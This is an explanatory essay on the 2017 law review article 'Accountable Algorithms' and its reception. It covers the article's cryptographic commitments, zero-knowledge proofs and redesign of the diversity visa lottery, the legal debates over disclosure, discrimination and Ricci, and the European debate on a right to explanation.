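# The Reception of "Accountable Algorithms" (2017) by Joel Reidenberg and Co-authors

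## What the article argued and who wrote it

"Accountable Algorithms", published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2017, is about how to hold computer systems to account when they make decisions about people, such as whose tax return to audit, whom to search at the airport, and who gets a loan or a visa. Legal scholars had by then argued for some twenty years that the remedy was transparency, meaning disclosure of how a decision system works, such as its source code (the program text that programmers write), its data or its criteria. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) disagreed, arguing that publishing source code is often unnecessary for accountability and often insufficient. They argued that engineers can instead build systems that produce evidence that outsiders can check, showing that the same fixed rules governed every decision.

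### The seven authors

"Accountable Algorithms" lists its authors as Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas, Edward Felten, Joel Reidenberg, David Robinson and Harlan Yu. The first four had posts or affiliations at Princeton University. Reidenberg was a law professor at Fordham University in New York, and Robinson and Yu were principals at Upturn, an organization that works on technology and civil rights. The names after Kroll and Huey are alphabetical, so Reidenberg's fifth place doesn't indicate how much he wrote.

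Kroll's place as first author is easier to interpret, because the article's central method comes from his Princeton dissertation in computer science, also titled "Accountable Algorithms", which a footnote credits. Gotsis (2015), in *Joshua Kroll will present his FPO, "Accountable Algorithms"*, a notice to the department's mailing list, listed the defense as scheduled for August 21, 2015, with Felten as adviser. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the abstract of a talk, Kroll used the first person singular and nearly the article's words to argue against relying on transparency.

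The cover page on the copy in Fordham's online archive lists Reidenberg as the only author, and its recommended citation names only him. The law review's repository entry lists Kroll and all six co-authors. The cover page probably omits the others because the archive collects the work of Fordham's faculty, but anyone who copies its citation leaves out six authors, including the one whose method the article describes.

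Reidenberg, who died in April 2020, had worked on privacy law for three decades and founded Fordham's Center on Law and Information Policy (Fordham Law, 2020). He came to Princeton's technology policy center as a visiting professor in 2013 and stayed on as a research collaborator, according to Princeton CITP's *Joel Reidenberg*. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) had argued that the people who design a network and choose its standards and defaults impose rules about information on its users, as legislatures do. The 2017 article shares that outlook, but Reidenberg and his co-authors did not say who wrote which part, and the resemblance is not enough to assign any passage to him.

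### Four objections to relying on transparency

Publishing a decision system's code, inputs and outputs would let anyone rerun its decisions and compare the results. Kroll and colleagues accept that full or partial disclosure helps in many cases, but they give four reasons why it is not enough to make a system checkable.

Some secrets are legitimate. If the tax authority published the signs it uses to detect evasion, evaders would stop showing them. A lender's scoring formula is a trade secret, and the law may forbid publishing its applicants' finances. Applicants who knew the formula could also raise their scores without becoming any safer to lend to, because a lender cannot know in advance who will default and relies on indirect measures such as credit history.

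Examining code also reveals less than one might hope. Analysts who read it can miss serious flaws. Heartbleed, a security hole caused by a common programming error, went undetected for two years in open-source software that anyone could inspect, and the best commercial bug-finding tools missed it too. Running the program shows only how it handles the inputs that somebody thought to try. Black-box audits, in which an independent examiner sees only inputs and outputs, have the same limitation, and they show little about why two similar inputs were treated differently.

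By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. But engineers can still write a particular program so that it is easy to check, and the article's proposal depends on this.

Randomness is a separate difficulty. Suppose a lottery program gives each entrant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Even if the code, the entrants and the results are all public, nobody can tell whether the results are honest, because a second run draws different numbers and the program could have produced any outcome. Even if the code is fair, a dishonest operator could run it a thousand times in a few minutes and keep the run in which a friend wins. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) used the same example in *Accountable Algorithms*, a short summary for a conference at Yale.

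Many systems also change so often that whatever their operators disclose is soon out of date. Companies adjust search rankings and spam filters to counter people who try to game them. Some machine learning systems, which derive their decision rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, adjust those rules after every decision.

Some of these objections apply more broadly than others. The importance of secrecy depends on the case. The rules of the visa lottery discussed below are in a statute, so nobody gains an advantage by reading them, and the applicants' privacy is the only reason not to publish everything. Change over time is mostly an objection to disclosing only once, since an operator could in principle archive every version of the system and every interaction that altered it. Randomness seems the hardest objection to answer with more disclosure, because an operator who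 publishes the random numbers from the winning run may have picked that run from several.

The 2016 summary describes the aim of "Accountable Algorithms" as design changes that supplement transparency and make it more effective, so the article is not arguing for secrecy.

### Procedural regularity and four tools for it

Kroll and colleagues want people to be able to check first for procedural regularity, which means that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. It requires that the same policy produced every decision, and that the decisionmaker settled and reliably recorded that policy before knowing who the subjects would be. Each decision must also be reproducible from the policy and the inputs, and no interested party may control any randomness involved.

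"Announced" is a little misleading, because the rule may stay secret as long as the decisionmaker can show that they fixed it in advance. The timing matters because a consistent rule can still single out one person. For example, a tax audit formula that adds weight for a certain postal code, gender and birth month may pick out a single filer.

"Accountable Algorithms" traces the idea to due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and cites an 1894 Supreme Court case on rules that apply generally. The article concedes that it is "more tenuous" to argue that due process requires its technical measures, and claims only that an agency runs no legal risk by adopting them.

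Software verification, the first of the four tools, means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Engineers write a specification, a list of facts that should always hold, and then prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, not just the ones they test. When the article appeared, aircraft makers already used the technique, and researchers had verified an entire operating system kernel, but complete verification was expensive and required specialists. The authors expected the cost to fall steeply over the coming decades.

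A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The owner of a digital file *x* uses a secret opening key *k* to compute a short value, *c* = Commit(*x*, *k*), and publishes *c*, which reveals nothing about the file. Later the owner can reveal *x* and *k*, and anyone can recompute *c* and check that it matches. It is computationally infeasible to find a different file and key that give the same *c*, so the owner cannot substitute another file. An agency could publish a commitment to its secret decision software in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and years later a court could order the agency to reveal the software and key.

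The owner of a cryptographic commitment can refuse to open it, or can have sealed nonsense in it from the start. Everyone would then know that the owner had misbehaved, but not how. A court might assume the worst, as US courts may when a party destroys evidence. To avoid this situation, "Accountable Algorithms" proposes using zero-knowledge proofs.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In one of the article's examples, a saleswoman proves that she has paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. For decisions, the recipe needs three commitments: A to the policy, B to the inputs in a particular case, and C to the outcome. The decisionmaker then proves the following statement, where only A, B and C are public:

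*There is a policy P inside A, an input x inside B and an outcome y inside C, such that P(x) = y.*

If A is the same across ten thousand decisions, the same policy produced all of them. Ordinary computer logs cannot prove this, because whoever controls the machine can rewrite them. In the abstract of a later talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, Kroll described the combination as an audit log whose integrity the public can verify.

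The same technique can prove some facts about the policy. For instance, to show that a credit score does not depend on gender, the software can compute each score again with the gender reversed, and the proof can include a check that the two scores match.

Random choices can make a program's results impossible to reproduce. The remedy is a seed, a short random value from which the program computes all its other "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. With the same seed, the program gives the same result every time, so a reviewer can replay it. But whoever picks the seed can pick the outcome. The authors suggest drawing it with dice or numbered balls at a public ceremony, getting it from a trusted outside source, or having several mutually suspicious parties each contribute a number, in a procedure where one honest contribution is enough to make the result unpredictable. Such sources have failed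 before. An insider rigged the machine behind an American lottery called Hot Lotto, and the 1969 draft lottery, which used physical capsules, turned out not to have given every birthday an equal chance. They therefore advise mixing several sources. Even a good seed does not help if the operator can reorder the cases to suit the numbers, so the order must also be fixed in advance.

### The visa lottery

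The article's worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the State Department awarded 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants to the United States. The Department sorted applicants into six regions by country of birth, put each region's applicants in random order, and took as many from the top of each list as a statutory formula allowed. The people selected still had to pass the usual screening.

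In May 2011 the State Department voided the results of the 2012 diversity visa lottery, stating in its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) that they did not represent a fair, random selection. It then ran the lottery again. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), managers had dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. The new program had a coding error and took 98 percent of its selections from the first two days of the entry period. It also picked several members of the same families. The contractor had tested only whether the regional limits and the total number of winners were correct.

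Kroll and colleagues raise a second worry, about favoritism. Some applicants suspect that the US government rigs the draw, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as evidence of secret collaboration. The article offers no evidence of rigging, but the Department could not have disproved it. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications secret.

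The redesign uses all the tools together. In outline, it would run like this:

1. Well before the draw, the Department publishes commitment A, to the lottery software. It also fixes a random value of its own.
2. When entries close, it publishes commitment B, to all the applications.
3. A public ceremony, perhaps with independent organizations taking part, produces further random numbers. These and the Department's earlier value together make the seed.
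4. The software combines the seed with something unique to each application, such as a short digital fingerprint of its contents, and ranks the applications accordingly.
5. The Department announces the result, or publishes a commitment C to it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that A applied to B with that seed gives C.
6. An oversight body examines the software behind A and checks that it does what the statute prescribes.

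The Department could not change the software after seeing who had applied, because A would no longer match. It could not edit an application after seeing the seed, because of B. Rerunning the program until a favored person won would be pointless, since the same seed gives the same list. Every applicant could check all of this without learning who else had entered.

Under the scheme, the proof in step 5 would have succeeded despite the 2012 failure, because the faulty program did produce the faulty list. An examiner in step 6 might have caught the error, as might software verification or the ordinary testing whose absence the Inspector General named as the primary cause. The commitments and proofs address the suspicion of favoritism, so the 2012 episode is rather weak evidence that the lottery needed them. It is better evidence for the more general point in "Accountable Algorithms" that somebody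 has to check software against the law it implements.

In a footnote, the authors acknowledge another gap. The proof ties the result to the applications in B, but it does not show that B holds the real applicants and nobody else. An operator could add invented entries and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone. Leaving out a real applicant is risky because that person could demand proof of inclusion, but no such person exists to challenge an invented entry. The authors call the problem "technically nontrivial" and refer readers to research on electronic voting, where election officials must show that no one has stuffed the ballot box. They leave a full technical analysis of the lottery outside the article.

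### Limits that the authors set

Kroll and colleagues do not claim that procedural regularity makes a system fair. A proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is sufficiently detailed, correct, lawful or good policy, and an agency can apply a terrible rule consistently. The tools can do somewhat more than show consistency, as in the credit score example, but only once someone has stated precisely what the system must or must not do. That is harder with machine learning, because no programmer writes the rule. Kroll and colleagues also read the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a legal reason to settle these requirements before a system goes into use.

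Lawmakers often leave statutes vague on purpose because they cannot agree on the details or foresee every case. Courts can settle the ambiguities as disputes arise, but a program has to do something definite from its first day. Whoever writes it must therefore fill the gaps, usually without expertise in the policy and with little accountability to voters. "Accountable Algorithms" calls on legislators and agencies to specify more of what they require. It advises computer scientists to build systems that a court can review afterward, rather than wait for a complete specification that will never come.

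They also present the tools as something to use alongside transparency and auditing where appropriate, and acknowledge that the methods can be inefficient for some applications. The most restrictive condition may be that designers have to build these features in from the start. An agency whose existing system keeps no commitments and draws its random numbers from the operating system cannot prove anything about the decisions it has already made.

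## Legal arguments over disclosure, proof and auditing

### The case for open scoring systems

Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, then law professors at the University of Maryland, made one of the fuller arguments for transparency in *The Scored Society* (2014), an article about credit scores. US law entitles consumers to see their score and four "key factors" behind it, but the scoring company does not have to disclose how much each factor counted. They pointed out that someone with a debt sixty days overdue cannot tell whether paying it off would raise the score.

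They wanted to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, access to the data, source code and programmers' notes. FTC experts would run each system on hypothetical cases and look for patterns tied to race, gender and similar categories. Scoring systems used in employment, insurance or health care would need a license. People would be able to inspect all the data about themselves, and software would show them how a late payment, for example, would change their score.

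Citron and Pasquale thought the calculations should ideally be public too, but they accepted closed review where a trade secret deserved protection. For individual disputes, they suggested neutral experts or a court order of confidentiality. They also thanked Felten, later a co-author of "Accountable Algorithms", for the idea that overseers should see the programmers' notes. Their position already differed from a simple call to publish source code.

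Kroll and colleagues apply the words "naive solution" narrowly, to publishing code, inputs and outputs as a way to verify procedural regularity. In the next sentence, they cite Citron and Pasquale and grant that disclosure helps in many cases.

The two articles differ more clearly over gaming. Citron and Pasquale saw too little evidence that borrowers would game a public formula, because the signals used in credit evaluation are hard to fake. They made an exception for incidental signals. If everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would arrange to have four. Kroll and colleagues drew much the same distinction in a footnote, giving annual income as an example of a measure that is hard to manipulate. So the disagreement is partly a factual one about how much a score depends on things that are easy to change, which varies from score to score.

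Citron and Pasquale want openness unless a company can produce evidence that publicity does harm, and even then the FTC would see everything. Kroll and colleagues instead want outsiders to be able to check a system that stays secret. Their cryptographic commitments could help provide the "immutable" audit trails that Citron and Pasquale asked for, because they make tampering with a record detectable. But Citron and Pasquale wanted the trails mainly so that people could understand and contest their scores, and a commitment doesn't make a record easier to understand.

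### Bias that starts outside the code

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replied to the article in the same law review's online edition. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Kim accepted much of the article's computer science, including the point that hiding race or sex from a system does little good because other data can stand in for them.

Kim objects that bias often enters from outside the code. An employer may train a system on prejudiced evaluations, choose the wrong measure of success or leave out a variable that matters. Kroll and colleagues list several of the same causes and give New York's stop-and-frisk records as an example. Black and Hispanic people made up 52 percent of the city's residents but 83 percent of the people police stopped between 2004 and 2012, so software that learned from those records might send officers after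 the same groups again. The two sides disagree about how much a system's design can do about such data.

Kroll and colleagues suggest some random hiring to correct biased predictions. Suppose a hiring program trained on biased records rates women as weak candidates. It recommends mostly men, so most successful employees are men, which reinforces the bias. Under the proposal, the employer would occasionally hire people whom the program rates poorly or cannot rate with confidence, track how they do and feed the results back in. If the women among them do well, the predictions improve.

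Kim replies that this depends on how the employer measures performance. The employer may score physical strength in a job that depends more on dexterity, or rely on supervisors who mark women down. Women may also actually produce less in a workplace where harassment or a lack of mentors holds them back. In each case the randomly hired women would get poor scores, and the new data would contain the same bias as the old.

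Kim also raises practical difficulties. Parole boards would have to release some prisoners at random, and banks would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants. Supervisors could not know which employees were hired at random, because knowing might affect their ratings. Random hiring can also teach an employer very little about bias when few applicants are qualified. To take invented figures, if only one applicant in fifty could do a job well, an employer who hired fifty at random would expect about one success, and the forty-nine failures might even reinforce the program's bias.

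Kroll and colleagues stipulated that gender does not predict job performance in their example, so the example does not cover some of Kim's cases. But a real employer can't easily tell whether that assumption holds, because the evidence would come from the same supervisors. Random hiring looks like a reasonable remedy when an employer has too little data about a group, but a poor one when the data misdescribe the group. Kim accepts randomness for predicting clicks on online advertisements, where no supervisor's opinion affects the result.

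Kim also examines a definition of fairness from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, under which similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, it amounts to this:

*|p(a) − p(b)| ≤ d(a, b)*

Here *p(a)* and *p(b)* are the probabilities that applicants *a* and *b* are approved, and *d(a, b)* measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision. If *d* is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

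The result then depends on *d*. Somebody has to choose the relevant features, which is a value judgment, and measure them. Suppose two applicants are equally good leaders, but biased supervisors have rated one much higher. The formula treats them as very different and allows them very different chances. The system still obeys the rule, and a proof that it does would be valid.

Kroll and colleagues concede part of this. A process can be fair to individuals in Dwork's sense and still be unfair to groups, and they think fairness to groups almost certainly matters more for policy. But definitions of group fairness conflict with one another. For a system that predicts parole violations, one could require equally reliable predictions for men and women, equal rates of false alarms, or equal rates of missed violations. Kim notes that if men and women violate parole at different rates, no system can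 meet all three requirements (except one that predicts perfectly). Cryptography does not help in choosing among them.

Kim overstates one technical point when concluding from the article's discussion of computability that no tool can guarantee how a particular program will behave. Rice's theorem does not imply this. The error doesn't affect Kim's main argument, because a fully verified program can still use biased ratings in its calculations.

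A zero-knowledge proof can show that a decision followed a rule without revealing how the rule affects different groups. Suppose an employer's software chooses 100 people from 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and selects 70 from one group and 30 from the other. The employer published a commitment to its rule beforehand and supplies a valid proof for every decision, so anyone can confirm that the same rule governed all 1,000 applications. The proofs do not reveal that the selection rate was 14 percent in one group and 6 percent in the other, which someone can find only by comparing the outcomes.

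The comparison also has gaps, because a black-box audit shows little about causes. The rule in the example might measure something the job requires, or it might reproduce a supervisor's prejudice. Without the proof, it would also be possible that a manager had quietly overridden the software in some cases. Equal rates can mislead too. In one of the article's examples, a company interviews the same proportion of minority applicants as of everyone else, but has encouraged only unqualified members of the minority to apply.

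The article's method could produce the missing comparison. An operator can prove that a secret rule passes a public test program, and that program could calculate selection rates from the committed applications. The public would learn the figures of 14 and 6 percent without seeing anybody's application. But this would be an outcome audit with cryptography added, so somebody would still have to ask for the figures, and the employer would need to know each applicant's group.

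Kim describes Kroll and colleagues as advocating technical tools instead of transparency and as skeptical of auditing. They are skeptical of auditing, but they recommend using after-the-fact analysis in tandem with design tools (p. 682) and write that investigations of fairness should always be open to later review (p. 679). Kim also wants both methods, but argues that outcome audits are indispensable when the goal is nondiscrimination, whereas Kroll and colleagues put most of their effort into design.

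### Correcting an algorithm after *Ricci*

An employer that finds a disparity will probably want to correct it, and the two sides disagree about whether US law allows this. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination or applying different rules to different groups, and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral has unequal results for protected groups. An employer may commit disparate treatment by trying to correct a disparate impact. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the Supreme Court's main decision on this risk.

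New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. It announced the format in advance, named the study materials and gave candidates three months to prepare. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city refused to certify the results. Frank Ricci and other candidates sued and won. The Supreme Court held that the city had rejected the results because of race. This was disparate treatment unless the city had "a strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the Court found that it did not.

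Kroll and colleagues draw two conclusions from this without clearly separating them. On page 692 they warn that the law may bar users of algorithms from revising their processes to correct discrimination after the fact. On page 694 they write that correcting an algorithm's results would trigger the same analysis as New Haven's refusal. In the example above, correcting the results would mean withdrawing some of the 100 offers and choosing other people, while revising the process would mean honoring the offers and changing the rule for the next 1,000 applicants.

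Kim argues that an employer risks liability under *Ricci* only if it takes something away from identifiable people. The Court emphasized what the firefighters had invested in the exam. Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid somebody to record the study materials, and another candidate, Benjamin Vargas, had given up a part-time job to study. Kim contrasts them with applicants to a call center that uses an opaque program to pick the top tenth. These applicants have not prepared for any particular formula and have no reason to expect the employer to keep it. If the employer discovers after some months that certain inputs are unjustifiably screening out minority applicants, and changes the program for future applicants, Kim argues that this is not disparate treatment and so the employer doesn't need a "strong basis in evidence" for the change.

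Kim's main authority is *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), from the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. A white officer had the top score on a 2006 promotion exam, but there was no vacancy for most of the time the resulting list was valid. The city gave a revised exam in 2008, let the old list expire and filled a vacancy from the new one. Although the city had acted partly to avoid lawsuits by minority officers, the court found no race-based adverse action, because the city had replaced a test rather than thrown out a set of results, as New Haven had. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a federal trial court rejected a similar claim from a white firefighter whose list had expired while city lawyers reviewed complaints about it.

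Both plaintiffs had places on an existing list, so they had more to lose than a call center applicant. They lost anyway, which is good evidence for Kim's reading. Still, neither case involved an algorithm, and both cities had other reasons for their actions. An expert had told Buffalo that its old exam relied on a thirty-year-old job analysis. The officer there had also chosen not to take the new exam, and the job went to another white man. An employer that adjusted its software every week purely to change the racial mix of its hires would have a weaker defense. The Buffalo court also considered whether the new exam had created a "materially significant disadvantage", a test that may no longer apply after the Supreme Court's decision in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024).

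The legal risk also depends on what the employer changes. Dropping a faulty input changes the rule for everyone, but setting a lower passing score for one group is disparate treatment on its face, because it applies different rules to different groups, whether the employer does it before launch or a year later. Many of the fairness techniques that Kroll and colleagues describe require designers to know people's race or sex. "Accountable Algorithms" asks whether using that knowledge to make outcomes fairer would count as disparate treatment, and leaves the question open. Designing for fairness from the start is therefore safer than correcting results, but it still carries some legal risk.

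Kim confines the argument to Title VII, but a public agency must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court did not settle in *Ricci* how that guarantee fits with disparate impact law, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the Court might apply strict scrutiny to some corrective efforts.

Kim's reading of *Ricci* is the better one on changes for future applicants. The passage the article quotes forbids employers from invalidating test results once they have made their selection criteria clear, which gives little support to the broader warning on page 692. The authors' caution is sound for people the system has already selected.

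In 2017 Kim was mainly defending employers' freedom to audit themselves, which does little for applicants if an employer chooses not to. A later article by Kim calls for regulation as well, according to *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination*, a February 2026 summary in The Regulatory Review. Disparate treatment law requires proof of intent, which is almost impossible to establish for an algorithm. Disparate impact law does not require intent, but workers need data that the employer holds, and the employer can defend its software as a business necessity. Kim therefore favors adding rules that, for example, require companies to conduct bias audits or disclose how their software makes decisions. Regulation can catch problems early but does not compensate people already harmed, so Kim would keep discrimination law alongside it. The summary does not mention "Accountable Algorithms", so it is evidence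 of how Kim's views developed, not of a further exchange with Reidenberg and his co-authors.

### Trade secrets and the public

A company can disclose its methods to a regulator without telling the public anything. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba discusses this problem in *Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight Institute essay about AI that governments obtain from private companies. The essay cites a study in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private enterprise.

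The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but only those that an agency controls, and it exempts trade secrets. Vendors that license software to an agency often keep control of the source code. A similar obstacle arose after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. NASA received dozens of requests for records, but FOIA did not cover those held by its main shuttle contractor. Requests sometimes succeed. For example, litigants have used FOIA to obtain a computer model behind the Environmental Protection Agency's policy on greenhouse gases.

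Bloch-Wehba criticizes Kroll and colleagues by name for a narrow idea of accountability. Bloch-Wehba argues that developers can satisfy it by explaining their procedures, without endangering their trade secrets, and that much can stay secret as long as the people affected are assured that the system followed the rules. Bloch-Wehba adds that this idea of accountability "says nothing" about democratic oversight or public participation.

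That last charge is too strong, because the article has a section on accountability to the public, which proposes that skilled outsiders verify a system independently of the organization that runs it. Ordinary participants could also check their own outcomes, as in the redesigned visa lottery. But nearly all of these checks test whether a system followed its rule. Someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong would need to know what it is, and the article's approach lets the operator keep it secret.

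Kroll and colleagues defend such secrecy by comparing it with the law of evidence. Courts regularly decide cases without seeing everything, because they exclude hearsay and illegally obtained evidence and limit disclosure of classified information. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a judge who excludes evidence is following public rules and the parties can contest the ruling, while a vendor who claims a trade secret is protecting its own business. Kroll and colleagues would, however, make vendors' secrecy conditional. They suggest that lawmakers either require the technical tools or make companies that don't use them disclose their code and data, at least to courts.

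Citron and Pasquale are less willing to accept secrecy. They argue that lenders would keep improving their scoring systems without secrecy because they want to avoid defaults, and that secrecy may slow innovation by keeping outsiders from building on existing systems. The Knight Institute essay suggests that government agencies could use their buying power to encourage disclosure, by weighing a vendor's openness alongside its price and making data sharing a condition of the contract. An agency could also require commitments and proofs in the same contract, but residents would still need the disclosure terms to learn what rule applied to them.

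## The right to explanation under European data protection law

"Accountable Algorithms" argues from US law, which has no general statute on personal data. The European Union has such a law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and includes rules on automated decisions. European scholars were therefore debating what an existing law meant, mostly whether it entitles people to an explanation when a computer decides something about them.

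### What the GDPR says and why scholars disagreed

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

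Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organization that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organization collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

The General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71 of its preamble, which says that people should be able to obtain one and to challenge the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not legally binding.

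In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. Under Articles 13 and 14, organizations must inform people before the processing starts, when there is no decision yet to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, so they thought it required the same general overview. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators supported this reading, describing Article 15 as a form of general oversight.

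The best argument for a right to explanation was that a person can use Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal, so "the logic involved" could mean the logic of that refusal. The German commentator von Lewinski read it roughly this way, as a quasi-right to learn the main reasons for a decision. Wachter and colleagues discussed and rejected this reading.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues cite page 638 of "Accountable Algorithms" in two consecutive footnotes, first to support the point that complex decision systems are technically hard to explain, and then to support the point that an explanation may mean little to the person who gets it. That page is about how little source code reveals when a machine has derived its rule from data. They cite the article here as evidence of a problem, and draw their solution from other sources, mainly analytic philosophy and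 research on how small changes to an image can fool a classifier.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes telling people what would have had to differ for a decision to come out another way. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. This gives the applicant useful information without requiring the lender to reveal its formula.

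To find such a statement, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that gives the desired result. If *f* is the trained model, *x* the applicant's actual data and *y′* the desired result, the program looks for new data *x′* that solve

*min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term penalizes any *x′* that does not produce the desired result, and the second penalizes distance from the real applicant. The program raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to the target.

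As with the fairness definition that Kim criticized, much depends on how one measures the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grades, on a scale where 0 was average. One student had an exam score of 30.5 and a predicted grade of −0.19. They then calculated what would bring the prediction up to 0. With their first distance measure, the answer was to change the student's race to −0.65, although race could only be 0 or 1 in the data. After they rescaled the variables and restricted race to those two values, the answer was an exam score of 33.0 with everything else unchanged.

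### One loan refusal, two methods

"Accountable Algorithms" (p. 669) describes a gender check in which a lender uses a zero-knowledge proof to show an overseer that reversing a refused applicant's gender would not have changed the score. The applicant still doesn't know what to do about the refusal.

Suppose a lender requires women to earn £45,000 and men £40,000, and refuses a woman who earns £30,000. The lender tells her truthfully that she would have got the loan at £45,000, which gives her no hint of discrimination. Checking whether the result would change if she were a man would not expose the discrimination either, because the lender would also refuse a man who earns £30,000. The check would reveal it only for applicants who earn between £40,000 and £45,000. So the lender should have to run the check on every application, or on the underlying scores rather than the yes-or-no results.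 Even then, the check would miss a rule that penalizes something associated with gender, such as part-time work.

Wachter and colleagues write that it is unclear how counterfactuals could help enforce fairness, and that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias.

The methods could work together. An applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough cannot check this without earning that much and applying again, and the lender may have changed its rule by then. If the lender had published a cryptographic commitment to its rule, it could prove to the applicant that this rule approves the same application with the higher income.

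### Doubts about explanation as a remedy

Some European scholars doubted that a right to explanation would achieve much even if it existed. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right could become as empty as the consent forms people already click through, which give them little control. The GDPR's rights cover only some decisions, and people often don't know that a system has made one about them. Data protection law also gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically do harm through the way they classify groups. A woman who learns why a lender refused her still can't tell how the lender treats women in general.

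Edwards and Veale put more hope in parts of the GDPR that depend less on the person affected. An organization must carry out an impact assessment before certain risky kinds of processing, and build data protection into its systems from the start. It can also seek certification or a privacy seal. Edwards and Veale wanted regulators and civil society groups to be able to review a whole system for accuracy and bias, instead of only challenging decisions on behalf of individuals.

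This is close to the view in "Accountable Algorithms" that designers should build systems so that outsiders can review them. But Edwards and Veale's examples of American ideas about public oversight are a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration and extensions of due process, not cryptographic proof. An impact assessment can also cover whether an organization should use a system at all, which a proof that it followed its rules cannot settle. However, the organization usually writes the assessment itself, and a reader may have no way to check that it describes the system in use.

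Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), an American group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, were more optimistic about explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* argued that AI systems should generally have to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human. They thought this feasible because the law requires an account of which factors mattered, which can be found by varying the inputs, and rarely of how the decisionmaker's mind works. A separate explanation system can supply a simple rule that gives nearly the same answers as the AI system for the case in question and similar ones.

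Doshi-Velez and colleagues would test whether gender affected a loan decision by running the application again with the gender reversed, as Kroll and colleagues would. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not cite "Accountable Algorithms", so their idea is similar but not a response to it. They count the comparison as an explanation, whereas Kroll and colleagues use it as something to prove. The difference matters when the lender runs the test, because somebody must then check that the lender ran it honestly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues notice this and suggest demanding evidence of which queries the explanation system made.

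They also compare explanation with two alternatives. Statistical evidence can reveal a bias that no single case would show, but it cannot establish whether a particular decision was wrong. Theoretical guarantees, such as the proofs behind encryption, are the "gold standard" where people can state both the problem and the solution exactly. They think most problems do not meet that condition. Explanation is most useful where the goals are unclear or the inputs may be wrong.

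One of their examples of a guarantee is a lottery, which is fair if it follows the right process, even though nobody can fully explain its random numbers. This suggests that the visa lottery suited the article's method unusually well, because nobody had to judge what makes a good winner, the way employers and lenders have to judge applicants.

### Kroll's reply to the claim of inscrutability

Kroll (2018), the article's first author, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people often make a category error when they conclude from the difficulty of explaining algorithms that nobody can understand some systems at all. Somebody built each system for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use, so outsiders can ask what the purpose was, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they know the system works. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects.

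For example, a credit model might learn that people in good clothes have higher incomes and repay more often. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily borrow a suit. A reviewer could reject this model without working out how it calculated any particular score.

Kroll's 2018 paper cites "Accountable Algorithms" for the point that disclosing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and for the need to design audit trails in advance. It goes further by rejecting an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. Kroll argues that such a right ignores effects on groups and leaves the operator's power over individuals unchanged. Explanations can also mislead, because a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer and people tend to trust machines. Kroll would rather require operators to document and test their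 design choices, and treat the careless use of a system that nobody understands as malpractice.

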